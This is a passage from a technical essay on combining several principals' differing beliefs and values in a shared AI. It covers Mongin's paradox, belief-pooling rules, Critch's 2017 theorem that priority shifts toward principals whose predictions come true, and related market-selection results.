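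Mongin's objection is less convincing when he extends it to cases without uncertainty. In a second version of the bridge story, everybody knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor better off. Cynics want the first effect and dislike the second, sentimentalists have the opposite tastes, and both groups support the bridge. Mongin thinks their agreement doesn't count in the bridge's favor here either. But when people who want different things bargain, each side normally accepts something it dislikes to get something it wants. If Mongin is right, the objection applies to every deal in which Coastland gets energy and Highland gets cures. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, accept trades that rest on different tastes, "because tastes cannot be wrong", and question only those that rest on incompatible beliefs. Their distinction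 is more usable for a designer who wants the parties to bargain at all.

### Unanimity only where beliefs agree

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restrict unanimity to policies they call lotteries, for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. The energy-only and medicine-only programmes are lotteries, because both nations accept that each succeeds with probability 0.6. The test-first policy is not, because the nations disagree about the pilot. The restricted condition requires only that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

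Gilboa and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the individual probabilities. For two principals,

p = v × p₁ + (1 − v) × p₂ and u = a × u₁ + b × u₂,

give or take a constant in u. The theorem covers people who satisfy Savage's axioms and can divide any event into smaller ones. By itself it allows negative weights, which further conditions can exclude.

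The part about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem applied to lotteries. The part about probabilities is more surprising, since the condition does not refer to society's beliefs. The proof starts with an event to which every individual gives a probability of one half. Everyone is then indifferent between betting on the event and betting against it for the same prizes. Society must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues show that if this holds for all such events, society's probabilities must be a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities.

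With equal belief weights, the AI for Coastland and Highland would give the pilot a 50% chance. The belief weights are independent of the utility weights, so an AI could take its beliefs almost entirely from Highland's engineers and still count both nations' wants equally. The theorem doesn't determine either set. According to Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, a similar 2021 result by Brandl does determine the utility weights, by rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1.

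Gilboa and colleagues had a political reason to want a positive result. If no rule could combine everyone's preferences, a governing party might feel excused from trying to represent the minority. Their theorem removes that excuse, but averaging beliefs has its own problems.

Averaging people's beliefs can give the wrong answer when each person has private evidence, even if they all agree. Mongin describes an urn of mostly black balls, with, say, 10% white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, that is, 0 or 2. Someone who drew a white ball will say 10%, the chance that the other person also drew white. Someone who drew a black ball will say 90%. If both say 10%, both must have drawn white, so the number is certainly even, but the average of their answers is still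 10%. The problem disappears if the two hear each other's answers and think again, which is one reason for an AI's principals to share evidence before anyone pools their beliefs.

Pivato and Tchouante raise the same objection to the restricted condition. It can force society to agree with a unanimous preference that everyone would drop after pooling what they know. They add that this private information can already be inferred from the states each person considers possible. A planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition therefore knows enough to pool the information properly.

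Averaging beliefs also conflicts with learning. Suppose the AI gives the pilot a 50% chance of working, the average of 80% and 20%, and then sees a test result that is twice as likely if the pilot will work. By Bayes' rule, the AI moves to 67%, Coastland to 89% and Highland to 33%. The average of the two principals' beliefs is now 61%, which no longer matches the AI's, although all three learned the same thing and reasoned correctly. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that a group which both maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule must combine beliefs geometrically, given continuity and a minimal unanimity condition. The geometric rule multiplies the individual probabilities, each raised to a power, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Values still combine by a weighted sum. With equal powers, the rule gives 50% before the test result and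 67% after it, which matches the AI's own update. For an AI that acts over many years and keeps learning, this is a strong reason to prefer Dietrich's rule to ordinary averages.

### Unanimity that does not rest on a bet

The restricted condition does not apply to most policies of practical interest, since people rarely agree on all the probabilities. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed a more permissive test, which appeared in its final form in 2014. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and if they would all still prefer it under some single set of beliefs, which nobody has to actually hold.

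The main example of a change that fails is a trade between Ann and Bill, who have one dollar each. Ann gives a probability of 2/3 to the oil price being above $100 in a year, and Bill gives it 1/3. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if the price is above $100 and Bill will get both if it isn't, so each expects to end up with $1.33. The trade is a pure bet because no shared probability would let both expect to gain, since it would have to be above one half for Ann and below one half for Bill. The duel fails in the same way.

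Agnes, a computer scientist, has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but is unwilling to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is only 30% but is willing to put up the $1 million for half the profit. Their beliefs are as far apart as Coastland's and Highland's, but the deal passes. Barry gains on average if the chance of success is above one in six, and Agnes gains at any chance above zero because she no longer risks anything. The deal moves a risk to someone who can bear it, and it would make sense even if the two agreed on the chance of success.

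Test-first also passes when compared with the nations' fallbacks, which are worth 25 to Coastland and 30 to Highland. If the pilot has a chance q of working, the policy is worth 15 + 75q to Coastland and 50 − 32q to Highland, so both gain from the deal if q is between about 0.13 and 0.625. Highland's estimate of 20% is in that range, but Coastland's 80% is above it. If Coastland is right, Highland gets only 24.4, less than its fallback. A stricter test, which Gilboa and colleagues attribute to Gayer, requires everyone to gain under each person's beliefs, and test-first fails it. A test by Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong requires the shared belief to be a mixture of the beliefs people actually hold. Test-first passes it because both nations gain at 50%, which lies between 20% and 80%. Gilboa and colleagues allow shared beliefs outside the range people hold because everyone may be wrong in the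 same direction.

Checking whether a suitable shared belief exists requires only the parties' utilities before and after the change, not their beliefs, and the computation is easy. This is an advantage because an AI that pools reported beliefs gives people a reason to misreport them. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) describes how bad this problem can get and cites a 2020 result by Bahel and Sprumont about procedures that take in reports of both beliefs and tastes. If such a procedure respects unanimity and never rewards a false report, it must let a dictator determine the outcome in each state of the world, possibly a different one in each state.

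But this test applies to particular changes and doesn't give a complete ranking, so it can rule out a bet without determining which of several acceptable deals the AI should choose. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler intend it mainly for voluntary trades, such as those in financial markets. They regard the 2004 rule as the relevant one for decisions that a country must make as a whole, such as whether to build nuclear power plants or go to war. A shared AI fits both descriptions, because the nations enter the agreement voluntarily but a single machine then has to choose for them.

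### Values from the people, facts from the evidence

In an older school of welfare economics, a planner combines people's utilities, forms its own probabilities from the evidence instead of deriving them from individuals' beliefs, and maximises expected utility. Economists call this approach *ex post* because it respects people's unanimous preferences over final outcomes, after the uncertainty is gone, but not their preferences over uncertain plans.

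In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin endorses this approach, with heavy qualifications. He argues that it makes sense to treat people as sovereign over their own values, but not over their beliefs about the world, which logic and evidence can show to be wrong. "Factual judgements should be scrutinized and criticized," he writes. On this view, ordinary unanimity wrongly extends people's sovereignty over their values to their factual beliefs.

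Mongin then points out a weakness, which is that the value people place on outcomes also depends on their factual beliefs. People think a hole in the ozone layer is bad because of what they believe it does, and a large fortune is worth less to someone who knows that he will die tomorrow. Similarly, Highland's 100 for "cures" may include a belief that the cures will be cheap enough to use. A designer can reduce the problem by describing outcomes in more detail, but can't remove it, because no description is complete.

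The ex post school also doesn't say where the planner's probabilities should come from, except to advise using all relevant information. The planner must also learn people's utilities separately from their beliefs. Mongin's example is an insurer who asks a panel of experts which new policy to sell. If the insurer can only ask which option they prefer, the answers mix the experts' values with their forecasts, and the insurer can't use the ex post method. An AI using this approach would need a good model of the world and a way to record what people want separately from what they believe.

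### Giving up the ordinary group agent

All these remedies weaken unanimity. A designer can instead keep more of it by building an AI that is not an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

The AI could use a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that it uses together because it cannot justify any single one. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) derives a social set that contains only weighted averages of the individual probabilities. This set preserves any consensus and adds no uncertainty beyond the disagreement. An AI for the two nations might use every probability from 20% to 80% for the pilot, and rank one policy above another only if it is better under all of them. With equal weights, test-first has a total utility between 73.6 and 99.4, so it ranks above energy-only, at 72. But the AI cannot rank it against medicine-only, at 78, and would need another rule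 to choose between them.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) lets both individuals and society have sets of probability distributions and imposes two conditions. Society must follow unanimous preferences, and it may rank one option at least as high as another only if at least one individual does. The first condition favours a small set for society, so that it can reach a verdict whenever its members do, while the second favours a large set, so that society suspends judgement when all its members do. The paper proves that under both conditions, either everyone with any weight holds the same single probability distribution, or one person dictates both tastes and beliefs. There must be a dictator even when everyone has the same set, if that set contains more than one distribution. Letting the AI be undecided therefore helps only if the designer also drops one of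 the conditions.

Another possibility is to let the AI's utility for an outcome depend on the state in which it occurs. Some people's preferences work this way. When they buy life insurance, for example, how much they value money depends on whether they will be alive to spend it. If the AI's utilities can vary freely between states, the weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities always satisfies unanimity. The AI for Coastland and Highland would then value energy more, relative to cures, if the pilot works.

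Under this solution, nobody can say what the AI believes. The table of 42, 22, 18 and 43 fits an AI that gives the pilot a 50% chance of working and values energy at 84 if it works and 36 if it fails. It also fits an AI that gives the pilot an 80% chance and values energy at 52.5 if it works and 90 if it fails. Both make the same choices in every case. Mongin dismisses this solution because it removes the paradox by removing the subjective probabilities that made the agent Bayesian.

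Mongin also tested a stricter theory by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, which recovers the probabilities from people's answers about what they would choose if they held other, specified beliefs. He doubts that people can make sense of the question. Under this theory, much of the impossibility returns. With two people, in each state, either the AI's probability equals one person's or everyone's utilities are the same up to scale. With three or more, dictators reappear only for events over which people's wants or beliefs differ enough.

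Mongin's complaint matters less to someone designing a machine than to someone trying to describe a rational group. A designer knows what went into the machine and can record each principal's beliefs and wants separately, even if an outsider couldn't recover them from the machine's behaviour. Critch's 2017 design keeps them separate in this way. It fully respects unanimity and abandons the single set of beliefs, so each principal's priority changes with the evidence.

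## Critch's 2017 theorem: priority moves to principals whose predictions come true

Critch's theorem of January 2017 describes the policy a shared machine must follow if its principals disagree about the facts and the only requirement is Pareto optimality. The machine must judge each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, and over time it must give more priority to the principals who predicted its observations best. Critch and Russell restated the result that October with a stricter definition of Pareto optimality.

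### One machine, several models of the world

The machine works for a fixed number of steps. At each step it receives an observation and takes an action, and the world then moves to a new state, which the machine may see only in part. Computer scientists call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The machine remembers its whole *history*, meaning all its observations so far and all its earlier actions, so its policy can respond to any of it.

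Each principal has a separate POMDP for the same machine. The principals must agree on which actions the machine can take, which observations it can receive and how many steps it has. They can disagree about what states the world can be in, how actions change those states, how reliably the sensors report them and what the results are worth. For example, one nation could describe an economy as households and firms and another as ministries and quotas, as long as both can assign a probability to the machine reading a given inflation figure. Each principal's utility depends on the whole sequence of states, so a principal can also care about the order of events.

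Critch also assumes that the principals have *common knowledge* of the policy and of one another's beliefs. Each principal knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. The theorem's algebra doesn't use this assumption, but it matters when the principals sign the contract. Suppose Highland learns during the talks that Coastland is eager to bet its influence on wet weather. Highland may suspect that Coastland has better forecasts and change its mind about both the weather and the contract. Common knowledge means that the principals have already taken one another's beliefs into account and still disagree.

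Critch later questioned how often people reach that point. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), he discussed Robert Aumann's theorem that two people cannot keep disagreeing if they have common knowledge of each other's opinions and started from the same prior (the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence). He said that people with different genes and cultures do not start from the same prior, and he doubted that they often have common knowledge of a disagreement. For example, two people might argue about whether a lack of privacy from AI systems would leave people distressed, then go home without checking what each means by "distressed". In his experience, longer discussion always uncovers some confusion or difference in information.

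Different priors help the 2017 theorem because they explain how well-informed principals can still disagree. The doubt about common knowledge counts against it, since two nations may sign a contract that depends on a disagreement they have misunderstood. Critch's paper lists a related gap. If Alice knows that Bob has made observations she hasn't, she will treat his beliefs as evidence and might give up some control over the machine in exchange for what he knows. Critch suggested that each player could state her beliefs as a function of the other's, with a stable pair of beliefs as the starting point. But there may be several stable pairs, and he had no procedure for choosing among them.

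### What the theorem requires

Each principal judges a policy by its expected utility under that principal's own model, before the machine has done anything. By these estimates, according to the theorem, a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are initial weights w_j, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, such that after every history h the policy chooses the α with the highest value of

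Σ_j w_j × P^j(o | do(a)) × E^j[U^j | h, α].

Here α is an action or a lottery over actions, and the sum runs over the principals. The other symbols have these meanings:

- P^j(o | do(a)) is the probability that principal j's model gives to the observations so far, supposing that the machine takes the actions it took. The "do" notation keeps the machine's own choices from counting as evidence about the world.
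- E^j[U^j | h, α] is the utility that principal j expects after updating on the history, if the machine does α now and follows its policy afterwards.

The value of an action depends on what the machine will do later, so a designer has to calculate the policy backwards from the last step.

The first two factors together are principal j's current priority. Only the ratio between priorities affects the choice, and for two principals it is

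current ratio = (w₁ / w₂) × P¹(o | do(a)) / P²(o | do(a)).

Critch illustrates this with Alice, who is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob, who is 80% sure that they won't. Suppose they start with equal priority. If the Horsemen appear, Alice's priority becomes 4.5 times Bob's, because she gave that outcome a probability of 0.9 and he gave it 0.2. If they don't, Bob's priority becomes 8 times Alice's, because he gave that outcome 0.8 and she gave it 0.1. Alice loses more priority if she is wrong than Bob does if he is wrong, because she is more confident.

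To be fair to both principals in this sense, the machine must judge how well an action would serve Alice by using Alice's own model, updated on everything that has happened, rather than a neutral forecast of its own. This holds even if her model has predicted badly so far. A poor record lowers her priority but doesn't change how the machine estimates her interests.

If the principals share beliefs, they agree on the probability of every observation. The factor P^j(o | do(a)) is then the same in every term and drops out, which leaves Harsanyi's weighted sum with fixed weights. The weights also stay fixed if the principals disagree only about matters on which the machine will never receive evidence. For example, Coastland and Highland might disagree only about what will happen after the machine's last observation. The machine would still use each nation's own forecast to judge what that nation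 wants, but neither nation would gain priority.

### The proof

The proof turns the problem of several principals into a problem with only one. For two principals, it has five steps.

**Step 1: weights.** Each policy is worth some amount to principal 1 and some amount to principal 2, each by their own beliefs, so it corresponds to a point on a graph. Because the machine may pick among policies at random before it starts, the achievable points form a convex set, and the separating-line argument applies as before. A Pareto-optimal policy maximises

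w₁ × E¹[U¹; π] + w₂ × E²[U²; π]

for some pair of weights. It makes no difference that the two expectations come from different models, because the argument only uses the points on the graph.

**Step 2: the mixture.** Now imagine a single invented problem. Before the machine starts, someone secretly tosses a weighted coin and writes the result, 1 or 2, on a card called B. The result is 1 with probability w₁ and 2 with probability w₂. If it is 1, the world behaves exactly as principal 1 believes, and the machine's score is principal 1's utility. If it is 2, principal 2's model and utility apply. The machine never sees the card, and the result never changes. On average, a policy π scores

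w₁ × E¹[U¹; π] + w₂ × E²[U²; π],

which is the sum from step 1. So a policy is Pareto optimal for the two principals when it is the best policy for this invented problem, given some pair of weights.

**Step 3: choosing well later.** A policy that is best for a single problem must also make the best choice after each history it can reach. Otherwise, a better choice at that point would raise the average score. Richard Bellman published this idea, the principle of optimality, in 1957. After history h, the machine should therefore choose the α with the highest expected score given h.

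**Step 4: two cases.** The expected score is an average over the two possible results of the coin toss:

P(B = 1 | h) × E¹[U¹ | h, α] + P(B = 2 | h) × E²[U² | h, α].

**Step 5: Bayes' rule.** Given the history, the probability that the card says j is proportional to w_j × P^j(o | do(a)). The machine's own probabilities of taking each action are the same in both cases, so they cancel out. Replacing each probability in step 4 with this product multiplies the expression by a number that does not depend on α, so the best action stays the same. The result is the formula in the theorem.

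With more principals, the coin becomes a die with one side for each of them, and nothing else changes.

Both 2017 papers have two misprints in this proof. They write principal 2's expectation in both terms of the average score. They also multiply the probability of each observation by the coin's weight, which would count the weight again at every step. Desai and colleagues give the construction without these errors, which don't affect the theorem.

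Critch told Filan that the result is easy linear algebra and that "the only thing special about it is bothering to think about it". He guessed that nobody had done so earlier because reinforcement learning researchers study decisions over time, other researchers study belief and disagreement, and the two groups had not combined their work.

The mixture does not require anyone to believe in B. Coastland, for example, does not think that a coin toss decided both whether its reactor works and whether cheap energy matters. Critch calls B a fiction that links "is" and "ought", in which either principal 1 has both the correct model of the world and the right utility function to pursue, or principal 2 has both. He notes that people often consider such a link a type error, but suggests that it might explain the common experience of seeming to discover the answer to a moral question. If someone's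 mind contained several such pairs of beliefs and values, observing the world would lead them to favour certain values. He offers no evidence that people's minds work this way, and the theorem does not depend on this idea.

### Zero weights and histories that never happen

When a weight is zero, the theorem's formula can allow a policy that is Pareto optimal under one definition but not under another. Suppose the shared AI could run the energy programme in two ways. Both are worth 60 to Coastland, but one is worth 12 to Highland and the other only 5, because it needlessly closes some of Highland's clinics. If Coastland has all the weight, both score 60, so the formula allows either. The policy that closes the clinics is not Pareto optimal under the stricter definition of October 2017, but it is under the looser definition of January, because no other policy would be better for both nations.

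In *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (2020), Che, Kim and colleagues show how the definitions correspond to the weights when the set of achievable utilities is convex. The looser definition corresponds exactly to weights that may be zero, so Critch's first version is correct. Desai and colleagues returned to the looser definition in 2018. Under the stricter definition, weights above zero always give a Pareto-optimal result, but weights of zero may not. If the edge of the achievable set is curved, some Pareto-optimal points can also be unreachable unless a weight is zero. This second problem does not arise for a machine with finitely many actions, observations and steps, because it has finitely many policies that don't randomize, and mixing them gives a set with flat sides. Critch and Russell's theorem therefore needs only a small correction: every initial weight must be above zero.

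For sets with curved edges, Che and colleagues prove that a point is Pareto optimal exactly when it survives a series of rounds. In each round, a planner keeps only the remaining points with the highest weighted sum of utilities. The planner may give some people zero weight in early rounds, but every weight in the last round must be above zero. In the clinics example, the planner could maximise Coastland's utility in the first round and still count Highland's in the second, which would keep the clinics open.

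A principal's priority can fall to zero during the machine's work, even if its initial weight was positive. If Coastland assigned zero probability to something that then happens, its product of probabilities becomes zero, and later correct predictions cannot raise it. The theorem then allows the machine to ignore Coastland's interests even where serving them would not harm Highland. This does not make the policy worse by Coastland's original estimate, because Coastland was certain that the situation would never arise. A designer could use a second round here too, to break ties in Coastland's favour. If every principal gave the history a probability of zero, the formula gives zero for every action, so the machine may take any of them.

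The "only if" half of the theorem is also slightly too strong. If a policy never sells the laboratory, its instructions for what to do after a sale don't affect anyone's expected utility, so a Pareto optimal policy would remain Pareto optimal even if those instructions were absurd. But the formula requires a sensible choice after every history, including those that only a different policy could produce. The "only if" half is correct if it covers only histories that the policy can reach.

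### Betting on the colour of a cake

All three versions of the theorem use an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake and 10% sure that it will be green. Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Neither cares about the colour.

Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it sees red and gives Bob the whole cake if it sees green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this to an even split, which is worth 20 to each. From equal weights, the theorem leads to the same policy. When the robot sees red, it compares three numbers:

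- The whole cake for Alice: 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5.
- Half each: 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 10.
- The whole cake for Bob: 0.5 × 0.1 × 30 = 1.5.

A robot with fixed weights cannot do this. Once it has seen the cake, the colour makes no difference to what either person would get from a slice. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot gives Bob everything. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it splits the cake, and above 2/3 it gives Alice everything. At exactly 1/3, giving Bob the whole cake ties with splitting it, so the robot could use the colour to decide. But Critch and Russell point out that Alice would then get at most half the cake, so she could not expect more than 20. The same applies to Bob at 2/3. Every fixed weight therefore leaves at least one of them worse off than the bet does.

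People often bet on facts that do not otherwise matter to them. Critch and Russell mention two friends who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer would not change what either friend does alone, but it decides who the person holding the money must pay. Similarly, the cake's colour decides what the robot must do.

The bet is attractive only if Alice and Bob disagree enough, because half a cake is worth two thirds as much to each of them as a whole one. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, the bet would be worth 18 to each, less than the 20 from splitting. Under the theorem, the robot would also split the cake, because on seeing red it would score giving Alice everything at 0.5 × 0.6 × 30 = 9 and splitting at 10. With equal weights, the robot bets only when each person is more than two thirds sure. Below that level the priorities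 still shift, but too little to change the decision.

In Critch's original version, Alice and Bob agree that there is a cake but disagree about how the robot's sensors will register its colour. In Critch and Russell's version, they disagree about the colour itself. The theorem treats both cases the same way, because priority depends only on the probability each principal assigned to what the machine observes. A principal can therefore lose influence by being wrong about either the sensors or the world.

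### Three wet years

Repeated observations move the weights much further. Suppose Coastland and Highland's AI will spend three years preparing and then commit to either the energy programme or the medical one. Each year it records whether the weather was wet or dry. Coastland gives each year a 0.8 chance of being wet and Highland gives it 0.2, and both think one year's weather tells them nothing about the next. The weather has no effect on either programme. The nations start with equal weights, and all three years are wet.

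| Wet years so far | Coastland's probability for this record | Highland's probability for this record | Ratio of weights | Coastland's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 | 94.1% |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.008 | 64 | 98.5% |

Each wet year multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each dry year would divide it by 4, so the order of the years doesn't matter. One wet and one dry year would return the nations to equal weights, and two wet years and one dry year would leave a ratio of 4.

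As before, the energy programme is worth 60 to Coastland and 12 to Highland, and the medical programme is worth 18 to Coastland and 60 to Highland. The AI chooses energy when Coastland's share is above 8/15, or about 53%. After three years, one kind of weather must have been more common, so Coastland's share is either at least 80% or at most 20%. Under the contract, the AI therefore chooses energy if at least two of the three years are wet, and medicine otherwise.

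Coastland thinks there is an 89.6% chance of at least two wet years, so the contract is worth 0.896 × 60 + 0.104 × 18 = 55.6 to it. Highland thinks there is an 89.6% chance of at least two dry years, so it values the contract at 0.896 × 60 + 0.104 × 12 = 55.0. If the AI ignored the weather and kept the weights equal, it would choose medicine for certain, which is worth 60 to Highland but only 18 to Coastland. Coastland would refuse, because its fallback is worth 25. Both would accept a fair coin toss between the programmes, but it is worth only 39 to Coastland and 36 to Highland.

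### Why both sides would sign

Before the first year, each nation expects to gain priority because it expects its own forecast to come true. A contract that moves priority towards the better forecaster therefore seems to both like a bet on favourable terms. Critch makes the stronger claim that the machine's policy is not Pareto optimal while there is still a bet that both principals want and the machine could settle. The theorem's policy settles such bets at every step until none remain that both would accept.

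Critch told Filan that he values Pareto optimality mainly because it makes agreement more likely, and he thinks that governing AI will require a great deal of cooperation. Negotiators don't know exactly how good the other side's fallback is. If a plan leaves out an improvement that would make nobody worse off, it may fall just below someone's fallback, and the talks may fail needlessly. Suppose Highland's fallback could be anywhere between 30 and 60, with every value equally likely. Highland would accept the coin toss, worth 36, only 20% of the time, but it would accept the weather contract, worth 55, about 83% of the time.

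This argument works only for a contract that the parties sign before the evidence arrives. After three wet years, Highland would gain from abandoning the contract, and Critch and Russell acknowledge that the principals must remain willing to uphold it once the machine has settled their bets. They expect contracts between people with different beliefs to contain such bets even if nobody notices them, and suggest that stating the bets openly might make agreement easier.

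The nations' expected gains also come entirely from their disagreement. If each year in fact has a 50% chance of being wet, the contract gives each nation the same average as the coin toss. If Coastland's forecast is right, Highland averages 17, below its fallback of 30. Critch described the result to Filan as an account of what Pareto optimality implies when beliefs differ, and he does not recommend it as a rule for sharing power. "I don't think that's how you should do things", he said. A designer who wants to distribute priority differently has to accept that some other arrangement would be better for every principal, judged by that principal's own beliefs.

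### How the machine avoids the impossibility theorems

The theorems of 1979 to 1995 show that a group must have a dictator if it insists on one set of beliefs, one utility function and respect for every unanimous preference. In the pilot reactor example, the nations' weighted sum favoured energy if the pilot worked and cures if it failed, in proportions that no ordinary agent could match. Critch's machine uses that same sum and chooses accordingly.

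The machine does maximise expected utility in the mixture, with one set of probabilities and one utility function, but that utility function depends on B. Cheap energy is worth 100 if the card shows 1 and 20 if it shows 2. In the older theorems, the group's utility can depend only on the outcome, and the card is not part of any outcome that the nations care about. The design therefore drops the requirement that the machine have a single set of values for real outcomes, independent of which model is true. It still fully satisfies unanimity, because a policy that every principal prefers raises every term of the weighted sum.

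The moving weights also resolve the conflict between averaging and learning. In the earlier example, a test result that was twice as likely if the pilot would work raised the AI's estimate to 67%, but it raised the equally weighted average of the nations' beliefs to only 61%. In the mixture, the weights move from 50:50 to 60:40 because Coastland gave the test result one and a half times the probability that Highland did. The average of their updated beliefs is then 0.6 × 89% + 0.4 × 33%, or 67%, as Bayes' rule requires.

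However, the same weights apply to the nations' utilities. When the test result gives Coastland's forecasts more weight, it also gives cheap energy more weight, even though the result is not evidence about whose wishes deserve priority. A designer could avoid this by keeping separate weights for beliefs and values, as Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's rule allows, but the machine would then refuse some bets that all its principals want it to take.

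## How fast priority shifts: the long-run rate and the 2018 experiment

Three wet years gave Coastland 98.5% of the priority only because the two nations' forecasts were so far apart. Principals who have talked through their differences will usually disagree less, so priority will shift more slowly towards one of them. The rate depends on how far each principal's model is from the truth.

### The rate

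Each observation multiplies the ratio of the two weights by P¹(o)/P²(o). On a logarithmic scale the multiplications become additions, so each observation adds log [P¹(o)/P²(o)]. Suppose the observations are independent and that o really occurs with probability p(o). By the law of large numbers, the average addition approaches

Σ p(o) × log [P¹(o) / P²(o)] = D(p‖P²) − D(p‖P¹),

where D(p‖q) = Σ p(o) × log [p(o) / q(o)].

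D is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far a model q lies from the true probabilities p. It is zero only if q equals p, and infinite if q gives zero probability to something that can happen. The equation holds because dividing both P¹ and P² by p leaves their ratio unchanged.

If Coastland's forecast of 80% is exactly right, its divergence is 0, and the divergence of Highland's 20% forecast is 0.83 (with natural logarithms). The ratio then grows by a typical factor of 2.3 a year and passes 1,000 after a little over eight years. At that point the machine will not reduce Coastland's utility by one unit unless Highland gains more than 1,000.

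Smaller errors take much longer to have this effect. Suppose each year really has a 50% chance of being wet and Coastland knows it.

| Highland's forecast | Average growth of the log ratio | Observations until the ratio is about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.223 | 31 |
| 60% | 0.0204 | 338 |
| 55% | 0.0050 | 1,375 |
| 51% | 0.0002 | 34,500 |

Halving a small error makes the process take about four times as long. With an error of one percentage point, it takes 34,500 independent readings, which would be 34,500 years for a machine that records the weather once a year but under ten hours for one that takes a reading every second. Real readings are rarely independent. For example, a second photograph of the same scene adds little, because both principals can predict it from the first.

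The table gives averages, and luck can delay the result. With a forecast of 60%, Highland still has about a 3% chance of having the larger weight after 338 observations.

### The same rule in markets

Economists had already found this rate when they asked whether people who forecast badly lose their money in markets. Blume and Easley's *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) works through an example in which traders all save the same fraction of their wealth and spend it on *Arrow securities*, each of which pays one unit if a particular event happens and nothing otherwise. The traders have logarithmic utility, so a trader who gives an event an 80% chance puts 80% of their savings on it.

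Suppose two such traders, Coastland and Highland, start with equal wealth and bet on the weather. Coastland puts 80% of its savings on a wet year and Highland puts 20%, so the price of a wet-year security is 0.5. A wet year multiplies Coastland's savings by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and Highland's by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which makes Coastland four times as rich as Highland. After three wet years, Coastland owns 98.5% of the wealth, the same as its share of priority in Critch's machine. The price is always the average of the two forecasts, weighted by wealth, and it changes as the beliefs of someone using Bayes' rule would.

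The numbers match because both problems have the same solution. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, also maximise a weighted sum of the parties' own expected utilities, here over ways to divide consumption. If every trader consumes something, the quantity

λ_j × β_j^t × P^j(history) × (trader j's extra utility from one more unit of consumption)

must then be the same for every trader j at each date t. Here λ_j is the trader's initial weight, and the discount factor β_j is how much the trader values the next period relative to the current one. Without the discounting, the product of initial weight and probability is Critch's priority.

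These economists had already combined decisions over time with differing beliefs, at least for dividing a single good, although Critch guessed that nobody had done so before him. Neither Critch and Russell nor Desai and colleagues cite them. Critch's setting is more general in that his machine's actions change the world, and its principals can disagree about what those actions will cause. In the market models, events unfold the same way whatever the traders do.

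According to *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000), Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that bad forecasters can survive if all traders follow the same savings rule and none of them maximises the expected logarithm of the next period's outcomes. Sandroni let traders choose how much to save, and proved that among traders with the same discount factor, accurate forecasters prosper most and drive the others out. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley extended the analysis to every Pareto-optimal allocation in their model and found that only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives.

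Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain why people would agree to an arrangement that ruins most of them. Over an infinite future, traders with different fixed forecasts expect entirely different histories. Each assigns zero probability to the histories the others expect, and is therefore willing to give up all consumption in those histories for more consumption in others.

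The market result depends on several conditions:

- Markets must be complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible event.
- The total supply of goods must not grow too fast or shrink too quickly towards zero.
- Traders must have the same discount factor, or patience can make up for bad forecasts.

For the third condition, Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index, log β − D, and prove that any trader whose index is below the highest eventually loses everything. Suppose again that the true chance of a wet year is 50%. A trader who believes 60% and has a discount factor of 0.99 has almost exactly the same index as a trader who knows the truth and has a discount factor of 0.97. Impatience would have the same effect in a shared AI, because a principal who cares little about later years would trade away influence over them.

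In these models, attitudes to risk affect how quickly the losers' consumption falls, but not who survives. When the weights reach 1,000 to 1, traders with logarithmic utility consume in that ratio. If both traders' utility from consuming c is −1/c, which makes them more averse to risk, the ratio is only about 32 to 1. If their utility is the square root of c, the ratio is a million to one. For an AI that runs for a fixed number of steps, this speed may matter more than who would eventually win.

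When markets are incomplete, traders with inaccurate beliefs can win. In one of Blume and Easley's cases, some traders are too optimistic about an asset and drive up its price. Traders with correct beliefs respond sensibly by consuming more now and saving less. The optimists save more, which eventually leaves the better forecasters with nothing. Accurate forecasters can rely on winning only if people can bet on everything. The parties to a shared AI could therefore slow the shift in priority by preventing certain observations from influencing whom the machine favours, but they would have to give up some bets they all want.

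### When every model is wrong

The formula compares the principals only with each other, so a principal can gain control with a bad model if the others' models are worse. If the true chance of a wet year is 50% but Coastland says 80% and Highland says 30%, then Highland's weight passes 1,000 times Coastland's after about 51 years.

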